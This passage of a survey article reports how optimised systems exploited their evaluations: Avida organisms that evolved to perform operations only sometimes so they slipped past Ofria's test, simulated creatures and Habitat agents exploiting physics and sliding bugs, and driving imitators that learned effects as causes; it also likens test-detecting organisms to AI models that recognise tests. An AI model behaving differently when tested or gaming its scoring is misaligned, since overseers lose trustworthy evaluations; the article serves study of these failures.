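Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment, so the inputs no longer distinguished the test from the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved that performed the rewarded operations only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues do not explain the mechanism in detail, but the organisms may have used the random inputs to vary their behavior, for example by performing an operation only when a certain number was odd.

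Suppose an operation doubles the replication rate. A mutant that performs it every time always fails the test. A mutant that performs it half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and if it passes, it replicates on average 1.5 times as fast as its parent. Its exact copies inherit that speed without being tested, because Ofria tested only new mutants.

Repeating the test would have helped only partly. A mutant that performs the operation with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability

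(1 − p)ⁿ.

With ten tests, a mutant that performs the operation half the time passes about once in 1,000 attempts. One that performs it 5% of the time passes 60% of the time and still gains a 5% speed advantage. More tests would therefore slow the rise in replication rates but might not stop it.

In the food experiment, varying the order was enough to make learning the best strategy, so the problem was the order, not the scoring rule. In Avida, varying the inputs solved only part of the problem. The rule for eliminating mutants was also flawed, because it relied on a single sample of a variable behaviour and organisms were not penalised for being slow during the test.

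Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and, as the experiment ran, eliminating any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because he now judged organisms by their replication rate in the population itself rather than in an isolated test, they could avoid elimination only by actually staying slow, as Ofria intended. The remedy was practical because a fast organism in Avida could do no harm before he removed it. Developers of AI models that can recognize a test have a similar problem, but they cannot always safely wait to see what a model does in real use.

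### How reliable the stories are

The 2015 paper on food describes only the corrected experiment and does not mention the alternation. Lehman and colleagues consider such omissions normal because researchers conventionally report their final successful experiments as if they had run no others. To collect the missing stories, they sent an open call to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published a selection of 32 anecdotes, with the contributors as co-authors. These include Ofria and all three researchers behind the food experiment.

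This makes the stories much better evidence than the tank legend. But they are still recollections, and they leave out numbers a research paper would give, such as how many connections the suspicious networks had or how far replication rates rose in Avida. Lehman and colleagues also chose the stories for being striking, so the collection cannot show how often such things happen. They conclude that surprises are common, which may be true, but volunteered stories from an unknown number of experiments are weak evidence for it. They suggest a survey of researchers as a next step.

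The collection is less exact when it retells other people's work. For example, it reduces Thompson's cell-by-cell tests of his tone detector to a single step in which he disabled every disconnected element.

Ofria had told his story thirteen years earlier in the magazine Discover (2005). In both versions, he eliminated beneficial mutations, the organisms responded differently to the numbers in his test, and they kept getting faster. In the earlier version, however, the organisms "stopped processing numbers" during the test, whereas in the later one they stopped replicating. They would then have lost only their extra speed, and their test results would have looked ordinary. The article does not mention random inputs or lines of descent, and in it Ofria says that he cannot get the organisms to stop adapting. He may have found the solution later, or the magazine may have left it out.

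The food story would be easier to check because Ellefsen and colleagues published their code and settings. Someone could restore the alternating order and see whether tiny networks evolve again. They probably would, because the alternating rule scores higher than even a learner with perfect memory.

A recent sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), presents 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Its sources are easier to trace because it lists where each anecdote came from and sets the researchers' own words apart as quotations. It mostly excludes tests staged to see whether a model would misbehave, and concentrates on surprises that arose during other research. Sixteen of the anecdotes are new first-hand accounts, which again depend largely on what the researchers remember.

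## Simulated robots that used errors in the physics

Simulated robots can exploit errors in the simulator. Every physics simulator only approximates the laws of motion, and if an error in the approximation raises a robot's score, training favors behavior that produces the error.

### Time steps and collisions

Real bodies move continuously, but a simulator advances in short time steps, often a few milliseconds long. In each step it adds up the forces on every body, updates the velocities, moves the bodies and checks whether any of them now overlap.

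The simplest way to do this, Euler's method, assumes that forces and velocities stay constant throughout a step. Take a limb that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. If *x* is its distance from the midpoint, *v* its velocity and *h* the length of a step, the method computes the next values as

x′ = x + hv
v′ = v − hω²x,

where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. Without friction, a real limb would keep the same energy, which is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting x′ and v′ into that expression shows that each simulated step multiplies the energy by 1 + h²ω². With steps of one millisecond, a limb that swings once every two seconds gains about 1% per second, which the drag of simulated water would easily absorb. A limb that twitches ten times a second ends the first second with about 50 times the energy it started with.

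Collisions cause a different error. A foot falling at 2 metres per second covers 2 centimetres in a 10-millisecond step, so it can be just above the floor at one step and almost 2 centimetres below it at the next. Many simulators then push it out with a force that grows with the depth, like a spring. A real spring returns only the energy used to compress it, but the simulated foot sank in without resistance, so the push adds energy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that simulators differ mainly in how they handle contact, and that a soft contact model can let a part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam.

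These errors do little harm in ordinary motion, which is mostly what programmers test. A search tries many strange motions and keeps the ones that score best. Even if only one motion in a million gains much energy from an error, the search is likely to keep it.

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), he warned that evolution would inevitably find and exploit any bugs in a simulation. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used Euler's method, and some of the creatures he was selecting for swimming twitched small body parts so quickly that the accumulated error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Because of a bug in the collision code, creatures he selected for jumping could launch themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts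 together in a certain way. After Sims fixed these errors, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator varied the length of its time steps, using shorter steps for robots with many cells because it treated them as less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which were simulated in long steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the floor. The group raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the rule for setting the step length. A fixed set of test motions might have missed this error because the size of the error depended on the robot's body.

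### Sliding along walls

Anyone who watched these creatures could see that something was wrong, but a similar fault was harder to notice in Habitat because its agents seemed to navigate very well. Habitat is a simulator from Facebook AI Research in which agents move through 3D scans of real buildings, and a public competition used it in 2019. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a method that beats another in Habitat would also beat it on a real robot.

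In the competition's point-goal task, an agent starts in a building it has never seen and receives the distance and direction of a goal. It has a camera and always knows its own position and heading. In the group's version, it can turn 30 degrees left or right, move forward 25 centimetres, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. A stricter score, success weighted by path length (SPL), is zero for a failure and otherwise equals the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, so a successful route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5.

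When an agent in the Habitat simulator walked into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and game engines have this rule because it makes movement smoother for human players. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through an obstacle. If an agent slid 15 centimetres along one side of a pillar and 10 centimetres around the corner, Habitat would record a move of about 18 centimetres, straight through the pillar. Agents trained by trial and error learned to take such shortcuts. The researchers' real robot could not, because it stopped whenever its bumper touched something.

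Removing the sliding without changing the scoring rule makes ordinary navigation the best strategy again, so the fault lay mainly in the environment. The scoring rule also contributed, because it undercounted the distance a sliding agent covered.

### Nine models in a room and its copy

To compare simulation with reality, Kadian and colleagues set up tall cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty. They scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into Habitat. They gave the simulated agent the same height and width as their robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot. The robot located itself with a laser scanner. The average error was about 7 centimetres, small enough to tell whether the robot had stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

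The group trained nine models in Habitat for 500 million steps each, using 72 scanned buildings that did not include the laboratory. Three models had a depth camera, three had a colour camera, and three estimated depth from colour images. For each kind of sensor, one model trained with sliding and exact movements. The other two trained without sliding and with random errors in their movements, one at half the level engineers had measured on real robots and one at the full level.

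Each model then made 45 trips on the robot and the same 45 in simulation, with five trips in each of the three layouts, three times over. The 405 real trips took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute. Under the competition's settings, all but one of the models succeeded on nearly every simulated trip, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

### The sim-versus-real correlation coefficient

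To measure how well one set of scores predicts the other, the group defined the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated across models. If model *i* scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models,

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

A value of 1 means that the simulated and real scores form a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and a value near 0 means that the simulated scores are almost no help in predicting the real ones. The following success rates are invented.

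| Model | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 96% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 98% | 30% |
| C | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 99% | 70% |
| Average | 60% | 97% | 50% |

The real scores differ from their average by −20, −10, 10 and 20 points, and the scores with sliding differ from theirs by −1, 1, −2 and 2. Multiplying each pair gives 20, −10, −20 and 40, which add up to 30. The squared differences add up to 1,000 for the real scores and 10 for the scores with sliding. The square root of the product of those sums is 100, so the correlation coefficient is 30/100, or 0.30. Without sliding, the products add up to 900 and both sums of squares are 1,000, so the coefficient is 0.90.

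The correlation coefficient is 0.90 even though the simulator without sliding ranks A and B in the wrong order and scores the models 10 points too low on average. The coefficient measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a simulator can have a high coefficient and still mispredict how often a robot will succeed.

For the nine real models under the competition's settings, the coefficient was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. The simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, argues that a low coefficient is a problem even when the robots perform well. Developers can't tell whether an improvement in simulation will help or hurt the robot, so they have to test most changes on hardware, which a simulator is meant to avoid.

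### Retuning the simulator

Kadian and colleagues then looked for the simulator settings that gave the highest coefficient. They kept the nine models unchanged and varied two settings of the simulated test. They turned sliding on or off, and they raised the random error in the movements from zero to the full measured amount in steps of a tenth. The best combination was no sliding and no random error. The coefficient rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 9 to 5.

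The competition's simulator had no random error either, so the entire improvement came from switching off the sliding. Simulating exact movements gave the best predictions, which is odd because no real robot moves exactly as instructed. The group suspects its model of the errors did not match the conditions in the room.

Nine models are a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.41 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.844 and about −0.55 to 0.75 for a correlation of 0.18. The group also picked the settings and calculated the final coefficient with the same nine models in the same room, which tends to inflate the result. A fairer test would have used new models in a second room. Reusing them is less worrying than it would be after a long search, because the group compared only 22 combinations and the one change that mattered has an obvious physical explanation.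 But the room held only large boxes that the sensors could easily detect, and the coefficient was sensitive to scan quality, falling by 23% when the group deleted 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces.

Part of the rise may also have come from a wider spread of scores, which has little to do with shortcuts through walls. With sliding on, nearly every model succeeded almost every time, so the tiny differences between them could easily have been chance. Switching it off made the test harder and the differences larger. SPL had not been so close to its maximum with sliding on, and its coefficient rose much less.

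The group's published scores give a rough estimate of how much the models depended on sliding. In a separate set of scanned buildings, switching sliding off lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for the three models trained with it and 0.17 for the six trained without it. Sliding evidently helps any agent that bumps into walls, but agents trained with it seem to depend on it more.

Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world, but their own robot trials do not support this well. The three models trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 on the robot, compared with 0.55 for the other six. However, those six also trained with random errors in their movements, which confounds the comparison, and the best model was one of them. There is much stronger evidence that sliding made the simulator a poor guide to which model to choose.

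### Recent studies of navigation

Later studies have mostly found higher correlations between simulated and real success. For *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) scanned rooms at a university with an iPhone, loaded the scans into Habitat, and trained agents to find the place shown in a photograph. They report correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. However, they ran the real trials in a single lounge with only ten trips per policy, so one chance success raises a policy's success rate by ten percentage points.

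A policy trained on a large collection of scanned homes succeeded on 50% of trips in the real lounge, and on 70% after further training in a scan of it. The group also trained two policies from scratch, each only on a scan of the lounge made by a different method. Both were nearly perfect in simulation, but on the robot one succeeded on 50% of trips and the other on 10%. Chhablani and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the loss of visual detail in that policy's scan.

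Simulated collisions can also be less forgiving than real ones. *GASE* (2026) describes a navigation policy that succeeded less often in simulation than on a real robot for this reason.

### Recent studies of robot arms

Most of the recent work concerns robot arms that pick up and move objects. Their policies are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Comparing these policies on real hardware is slow. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of six real scenes from short videos and tested four policies in both the real scenes and the copies. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81.

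They also tested the policies on LIBERO, an older, widely used simulated benchmark. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although some did well on real robots and others did badly. As in Habitat, the scores were too close to the maximum to separate good policies from bad ones.

The copies predicted real performance well only after the group had briefly retrained each policy on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this retraining, small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects, disrupted the policies. Too much retraining made the predictions worse again.

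Because a correlation can hide errors in the ranking, Jain and colleagues also report a second measure, mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. It then averages these gaps over all the policies, so zero is a perfect result. In the invented table above, the average is 20 points with sliding and 5 points without.

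*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated scores for picking up objects and the results of 752 real trials. These came from RoboArena, a benchmark that several laboratories run on their own robots, so the simulated rooms were not copies of the real ones. The study had fewer real trials for opening and closing drawers and doors, and it did not check its navigation scores against real robots.

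*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators directly, with less encouraging results. It tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks while changing the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. The average correlations between simulated and real results were 0.785 for a simulator called REALM, 0.725 for VLA-Arena and 0.402 for SIMPLER. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.987 when the wording changed but only 0.241 when the lighting and image quality did, so a developer who had checked it on wording alone would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

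Light retraining inside REALM raised its average to 0.878. But with 20 demonstrations per task instead of 10, the simulator became worse than before at showing which changes hurt a policy most. The study has the same weakness as the Habitat one, since it used the same five policies to find the best amount of retraining and to report the improvement. The study cautions that its results are not a definitive ranking of simulators.

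A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give inaccurate success rates. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator preserved the comparison between policies, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. A developer could use those scores to choose a policy, but not to decide whether it is reliable enough to sell.

Total scores also don't show why a policy failed. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined more than ten policies and found many failures in which the robot put an object in the right place and the simulator then flung it away. The same kind of contact error launched Sims's jumpers, but here it counts against the policy. The error happens in a single physics step, between two frames of video, so a recording shows a can flying off but not what launched it. The study therefore introduces a program that records every physics step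 and flags any object that starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. The program then replays the episode exactly and reruns it with one simulator setting changed, thus intervening on the simulator instead of the policy.

### Testing in a simulator and training in one

The Habitat agents learned in the simulator, so training could reward them for exploiting its errors. The robot-arm policies that Jain and Kim tested had learned mainly from recordings of real robots. They had little opportunity to adapt to a simulator's mistakes, so a high correlation among them is poor evidence that the same simulator would be safe to train in. The lounge policies of Chhablani and colleagues that were nearly perfect in simulation had trained only in the scan.

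The difference is especially clear with learned simulators, in which a neural network predicts what will happen next instead of calculating it from the laws of physics. In 2025, Jain and colleagues found that one such simulator ranked policies badly and often produced impossible images when a robot touched an object. *RoboWorld* (2026) did much better at evaluating eight existing policies, with a correlation of 0.989 between its scores and the RoboArena results.

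*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on walking policies trained inside learned simulators of a four-legged robot. In several of these simulators, the policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator. Training had led them into positions and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that worked, and there the learned simulators made errors that favoured the policies. The simulators had predicted held-out recordings accurately, but none of the 10,000 recorded moments was a fall, so they had no examples of falling to learn from.

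## Driving systems that learned effects as causes

A system that imitates a human driver can learn to rely on the wrong features of its recordings, including effects of the driver's own actions. This can happen even though the system, unlike the agents in Habitat, has no score to exploit.

Engineers increasingly train driving systems end to end, so that one neural network turns camera images and a route into a planned path. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), they most often use behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. They record what an expert driver saw and did at each moment, then train the network to predict the action from the observation. This avoids the need to design a reward or put an untrained network on the road. But the recordings show only the results of the expert's driving, whereas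 a network driving the car sees the results of its own actions.

### The brake light

The best-known example of a driving system learning an effect as a cause is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn from the same recordings of a driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well. The network with the dashboard has learned to brake only when the light is on. It treats an effect of braking as its cause, a mistake known as causal confusion. The researchers also tested the idea in simpler settings.

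An example with invented numbers shows why training would favor the light. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second, the driver brakes four times a minute, and the light in each frame shows what the driver was doing one frame earlier. A network that follows the light is wrong only when the driver presses or releases the pedal, which is 8 of the 600 frames in a minute. A network that responds to pedestrians and is right on 95% of frames gets 30 wrong. Held-out recordings would give the same ranking, because a human operated the brake in those too. When the network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so it never brakes.

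De Haan and colleagues describe the expert's action as depending on some features of the scene, the causes, and not on the others, which they call nuisance variables. The light is a nuisance variable that correlates with braking because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. To drive safely, a policy has to predict

P(A | do(X)),

the probability that the expert takes action *A* if someone sets the features *X* by hand. If a passenger rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would brake exactly as before. The recordings contain no such intervention.

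### More information, worse performance

To test the idea, the group used five simple tasks: driving an underpowered car out of a valley (MountainCar), making a simulated one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the imitator also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. In the original version, it received random noise or the unaltered screen instead. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

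All the imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. With enough demonstrations, imitators trained on the original version approached the expert's score, but those trained on the confounded version needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, imitators that saw the extra number predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Dequan Wang and others' results on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network received the car's recent path as input and the other did not.

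| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The collision counts vary too much to prove anything alone, but all three driving measures favor the network that knew less.

### Searching for the right causes

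If a scene has *n* features, each may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. Hopper, with 14 features, has 16,384. Training a separate policy for each set would take too long, so de Haan and colleagues trained one network to cover them all. For each training example they drew a random list *G* of ones and zeros, one per feature, and multiplied the features by it, which blanked out some of them. The network received the remaining features and the list itself:

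π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G).

After training, choosing a list *G* selects the policy that uses only those features.

The second stage finds the best list in one of two ways. If the imitator can act in the environment, it plays an episode with one list, records the total reward, and tries another. A linear regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the reward, and the search then draws promising lists more often. The regression needs only one weight per feature, so the search does not have to test every list. Alternatively, the group collects situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do in them, and picks the list whose policy best matches the answers.

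Recordings alone would not have been enough to identify the causes of the expert's actions. In MountainCar, each feature carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's next action. Given the previous state and action, this fell to 0.03 bits or less for every feature, including the true causes. The previous state and action determine the car's position exactly, so the position adds no information once they are known. A standard algorithm for finding causes in recorded data would therefore have wrongly ruled out the car's position as a cause of the expert's actions.

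Imitators that acted in the environment came close to the unconfounded score on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, an established method that also involves acting in the environment, took about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. On Pong and UpNDown, the search also matched the unconfounded version, and in Pong it correctly kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. Asking the expert worked on MountainCar and Hopper but failed on the Atari games.

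The method needs features that separate causes from nuisance variables. When the group mixed MountainCar's features together with a random rotation, the score fell from −137 to −145 for the version that tests policies by acting, and from −140 to −165 for the version that queries an expert. Camera images don't provide separate features, so for the Atari games another network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), which adapts the approach to robot arms, works with 153,600 numbers per image and notes that it would be impossible to try every possible set of them. De Haan and colleagues did not try their method on driving, where testing candidate policies on a real road would involve letting bad policies control the car.

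### Copying the previous action

Few driving systems have a brake light in view, but many see several recent frames. A policy can infer the driver's last action from the difference between two frames and learn to repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this failure the copycat problem. In a recording of a car that waits at a red light and then drives off, a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the moment the light turns green, but when the same policy drives the car itself, it waits at the light forever.

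Imitators are prone to copying their previous action when actions change slowly and the observations reveal the previous one. To detect this, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from only the nine before it, for both experts and imitators in six simulated robot tasks. The imitators' actions were more predictable than the experts' in every task. In Hopper, the prediction error for imitators was about an eighth of that for the expert. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

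In five of the six tasks, imitators that saw two frames did better than those that saw one, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. They still fell well short of the experts. The group therefore kept the frame history and tried to remove only the harmful part of it. One network summarised the frames, and a second was trained to predict the previous action from the summary and the correct current action. The first network was trained to make that prediction fail. Because the second network already had the current action, the summary only had to lose information about the previous action that was useless for predicting the current one.

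In Hopper, this made predictions of the expert's next action about ten times less accurate, but raised the score from 293 to 683. Adding a penalty on the amount of information in the summary raised the score to 1,086, while the expert scored 1,780. The gains on tasks with camera images were not significant, but *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) later reported success with images, including in the driving simulator CARLA.

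How much a policy copies its previous actions may also depend on the kind of network. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found the opposite fault in some modern robot policies, whose actions depend too little on previous ones.

### Cars that stay stopped

According to *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025), Yann LeCun and his colleagues first reported this problem and avoided it by giving their off-road vehicle a single frame at a time. But combining a single frame with a speedometer reading can also cause it.

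In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in CARLA to drive from one image, the car's speed and a command such as "take the next right". Some of the cars stopped and never drove off again. In the training data, a stationary car, such as one waiting at a red light, almost always remains stationary in the next frame. The networks had learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The group calls this the inertia problem.

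An episode counted as an inertia failure if the car ran out of time after at least eight seconds without using the throttle. The share of these failures rose as the training data grew from 2 hours to 100. The extra hours mostly added ordinary driving, including waiting, and relatively few new examples of when to start.

The network needs the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, so Codevilla and colleagues kept that input and made the network also predict the speed from the image. This encouraged it to use visual evidence, such as traffic lights and free space ahead. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

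Reducing inertia may cause more collisions, because the car is quicker to start, so *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) measured both. Its model selects the likely causes of the driver's actions and bases its driving on them. It reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%.

### The objection from feedback

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that feedback explains these failures without a theory of mistaken causes. The learner makes a small error, which changes its next input, and the unfamiliar input leads to another error. For example, a car that brakes by mistake then receives input showing that it has just braked, so it brakes again.

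Suppose a policy makes an error in a fraction ε of its decisions over a trip of *T* steps. If it recovers from each error at once, it makes about Tε errors in total. If an error can throw it off course for the rest of the trip, the total can grow in proportion to T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, a policy that recovers at once makes one wrong decision on average, while one that never recovers spends an average of about 370 steps off course.

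Spencer and colleagues also dispute the word "confounder". Strictly, the observed situation *s* and the expert's action *a* are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s). De Haan and colleagues had named the previous state and action as the confounder, but the recordings include both. With unlimited, varied data and a flexible enough network, plain cloning would recover the expert's policy. In the invented brake-light example, a network that made no errors would have to get the 8 difficult frames right, which it could do only by using the view of the road. Real networks make some errors, and reliance on the light concentrates them when the driver starts or stops braking.

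They are right about the definition, since the brake light is a hidden confound only in the broad sense, not the narrow causal one. They also concede that if the expert reacts to something missing from the recordings, de Haan and colleagues are correct, and even unlimited data will not help.

Under both diagnoses, the model should predict accurately but drive badly, and covering the dashboard should help, so neither observation can settle the dispute. The diagnoses differ on how much more data and a better network would help. Spencer and colleagues cloned experts on seven standard tasks, using 25 demonstrations each, and mostly came close to the expert's score. In Hopper, for example, the imitator scored 3,258 and the expert 3,554. They also report reasonable results from repeating earlier experiments, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with better training and different networks.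 De Haan and colleagues had also found that more demonstrations sometimes closed the gap.

The inertia failures in CARLA are consistent with either diagnosis. They increased with more data, which seems to support the opposite conclusion, but the added hours lacked variety. The expert was also a program with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so its actions may have had causes that were missing from the network's input.

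The diagnoses lead to different remedies. If the trouble is a mistaken cause, engineers should find the misleading input and remove it. If it is feedback, they can keep the input and train the policy for the situations it will get into. Spencer and colleagues divide these problems by difficulty:

- **Easy:** the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, so more data is enough.
- **Moderate:** the network cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation that the learner will reach. Engineers can run the learner in a simulator, see where it ends up, and give more weight to demonstrations from similar situations.
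- **Hard:** the learner reaches situations that the expert never visited. Someone then has to ask the expert what to do in them, as in a widely used method called DAgger.

For the moderate case, each demonstration gets a weight of

ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s),

where ρ is how often each driver encounters situation *s*. If a learner often drifts towards the kerb and the expert rarely did, the few recordings of the expert steering back count for more. In theory this keeps the total error proportional to Tε. The standard tasks were too easy to show whether it helps in practice, and it relies on a simulator that resembles the real road.

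For a dashboard light, removal is clearly the better remedy because the system loses nothing it needs to drive. Speed and recent motion are harder to do without, so correcting the training data makes more sense for them.

### Causes that the learner cannot see

Recent work has concentrated on the case that Spencer and colleagues conceded, in which the expert knows things the imitator can't observe. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, point out that the expert programs in CARLA brake for cars and pedestrians hidden behind other objects. The camera shows no reason to brake, so an imitator can only associate the braking with something else in the picture. The group limited the expert's knowledge to roughly what the imitator's sensors could detect. They also removed some other mismatches, such as the imitator's vaguer knowledge of the route, and the resulting policies set new records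 for driving in CARLA. This approach removes the hidden cause, but it works only if engineers control what the expert can perceive, and they can't stop a human driver from noticing things that a camera misses.

Practice in the environment can also help. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites a proof that imitators trained this way can eventually match an expert who knows more than they do, whereas those trained only on recordings come to rely on misleading features.

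Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use recordings alone and include the hidden causes in the model. They write the recorded action as

a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + e_t.

Here s_t is the recorded situation, u_t is something the expert knew but nobody recorded, and e_t is noise that was neither recorded nor known to the expert, such as a gust of wind that affects both the vehicle's motion and its controls. Ordinary cloning mixes up the expert's decisions with the effects of the wind.

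To separate them, the group assumes that the noise fades, so that a gust now has nothing to do with events more than *k* steps ago. The older history h_{t−k} still helps to predict the present situation but not the present gust. Economists call such a variable an instrument. The group looks for a policy π whose errors have an average of zero given the older history:

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

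In practice, one model learns to generate plausible recent events from the older history, and the policy trains on these generated events. The actual gust can no longer mislead the policy, while the history still contains information about what the expert knew.

The method outperformed earlier ones in a simulation of airline ticket pricing and in three simulated robot tasks. Its advantage shrank as *k* grew, because older events are less informative about the present. The method also requires that noise be added to the action, and it needs a value of *k* that users generally cannot verify. Shao and colleagues did not test it on driving.

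### Recent end-to-end driving systems

Much of the evidence on end-to-end systems comes from open-loop tests, which score how close a network's planned path is to the one the human driver took from each recorded moment. The network never controls the car, so its errors cannot build up. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, usually in a simulator.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, showed that an open-loop test may reveal little about a driving system. They trained a small network with no camera input, using only the car's speed, acceleration, rate of turn and driving command. On nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives, its planned paths differed from the recorded ones by an average of 0.35 metres. Two leading camera-based systems, VAD and UniAD, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres when they were also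 given data on the car's motion. Without that data, their errors rose to 1.25 and 1.03 metres.

The group then changed VAD's inputs. With blank camera images, VAD could no longer detect objects, but its plans barely changed. Changing the speed reading altered the plans greatly, and a reading of 100 metres per second produced absurd ones. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data, so carrying on as before is usually correct. Li and colleagues also found that the paths planned by the network without a camera hit the kerb in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD. This difference did not show up in the usual scores.

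Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a closed-loop test in which the past no longer determines the right action. They made about 9,096 scenarios from 3,888 recorded scenes by giving the car alternative destinations, so that the same second of history might precede a left turn, a right turn or driving straight on. A planner trained by imitation reached its destination in 31% of the scenarios, and one trained by both imitation and trial and error reached it in 50%. The combined planner got stuck less often than the imitator (1% versus 45%), but it collided more often (22% versus 16%) and left the road more often (27% versus 9%). The comparison does not isolate the effect of copying, because the combined planner also received the destination as an input, while the imitator followed whichever of its predicted paths ended nearest the destination.

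Designers still give driving systems the car's own motion as an input, but with more safeguards. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) adds a separate branch that plans from the surroundings alone. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) gives its planner five steps of past position, heading, speed and acceleration, but adds a camera-based module that can only slow the car down.

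Another hope is that a model will attend to the right causes if it first has to explain its decision in words. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this on five video-language models of up to seven billion parameters. They trained each model on accident videos, with and without a step in which it explains what would have prevented the accident. The explanations mainly made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, chose to stop in 46% of the cases that required it, up from 22%, but kept its speed in 45% of the cases that required that, down from 59%.

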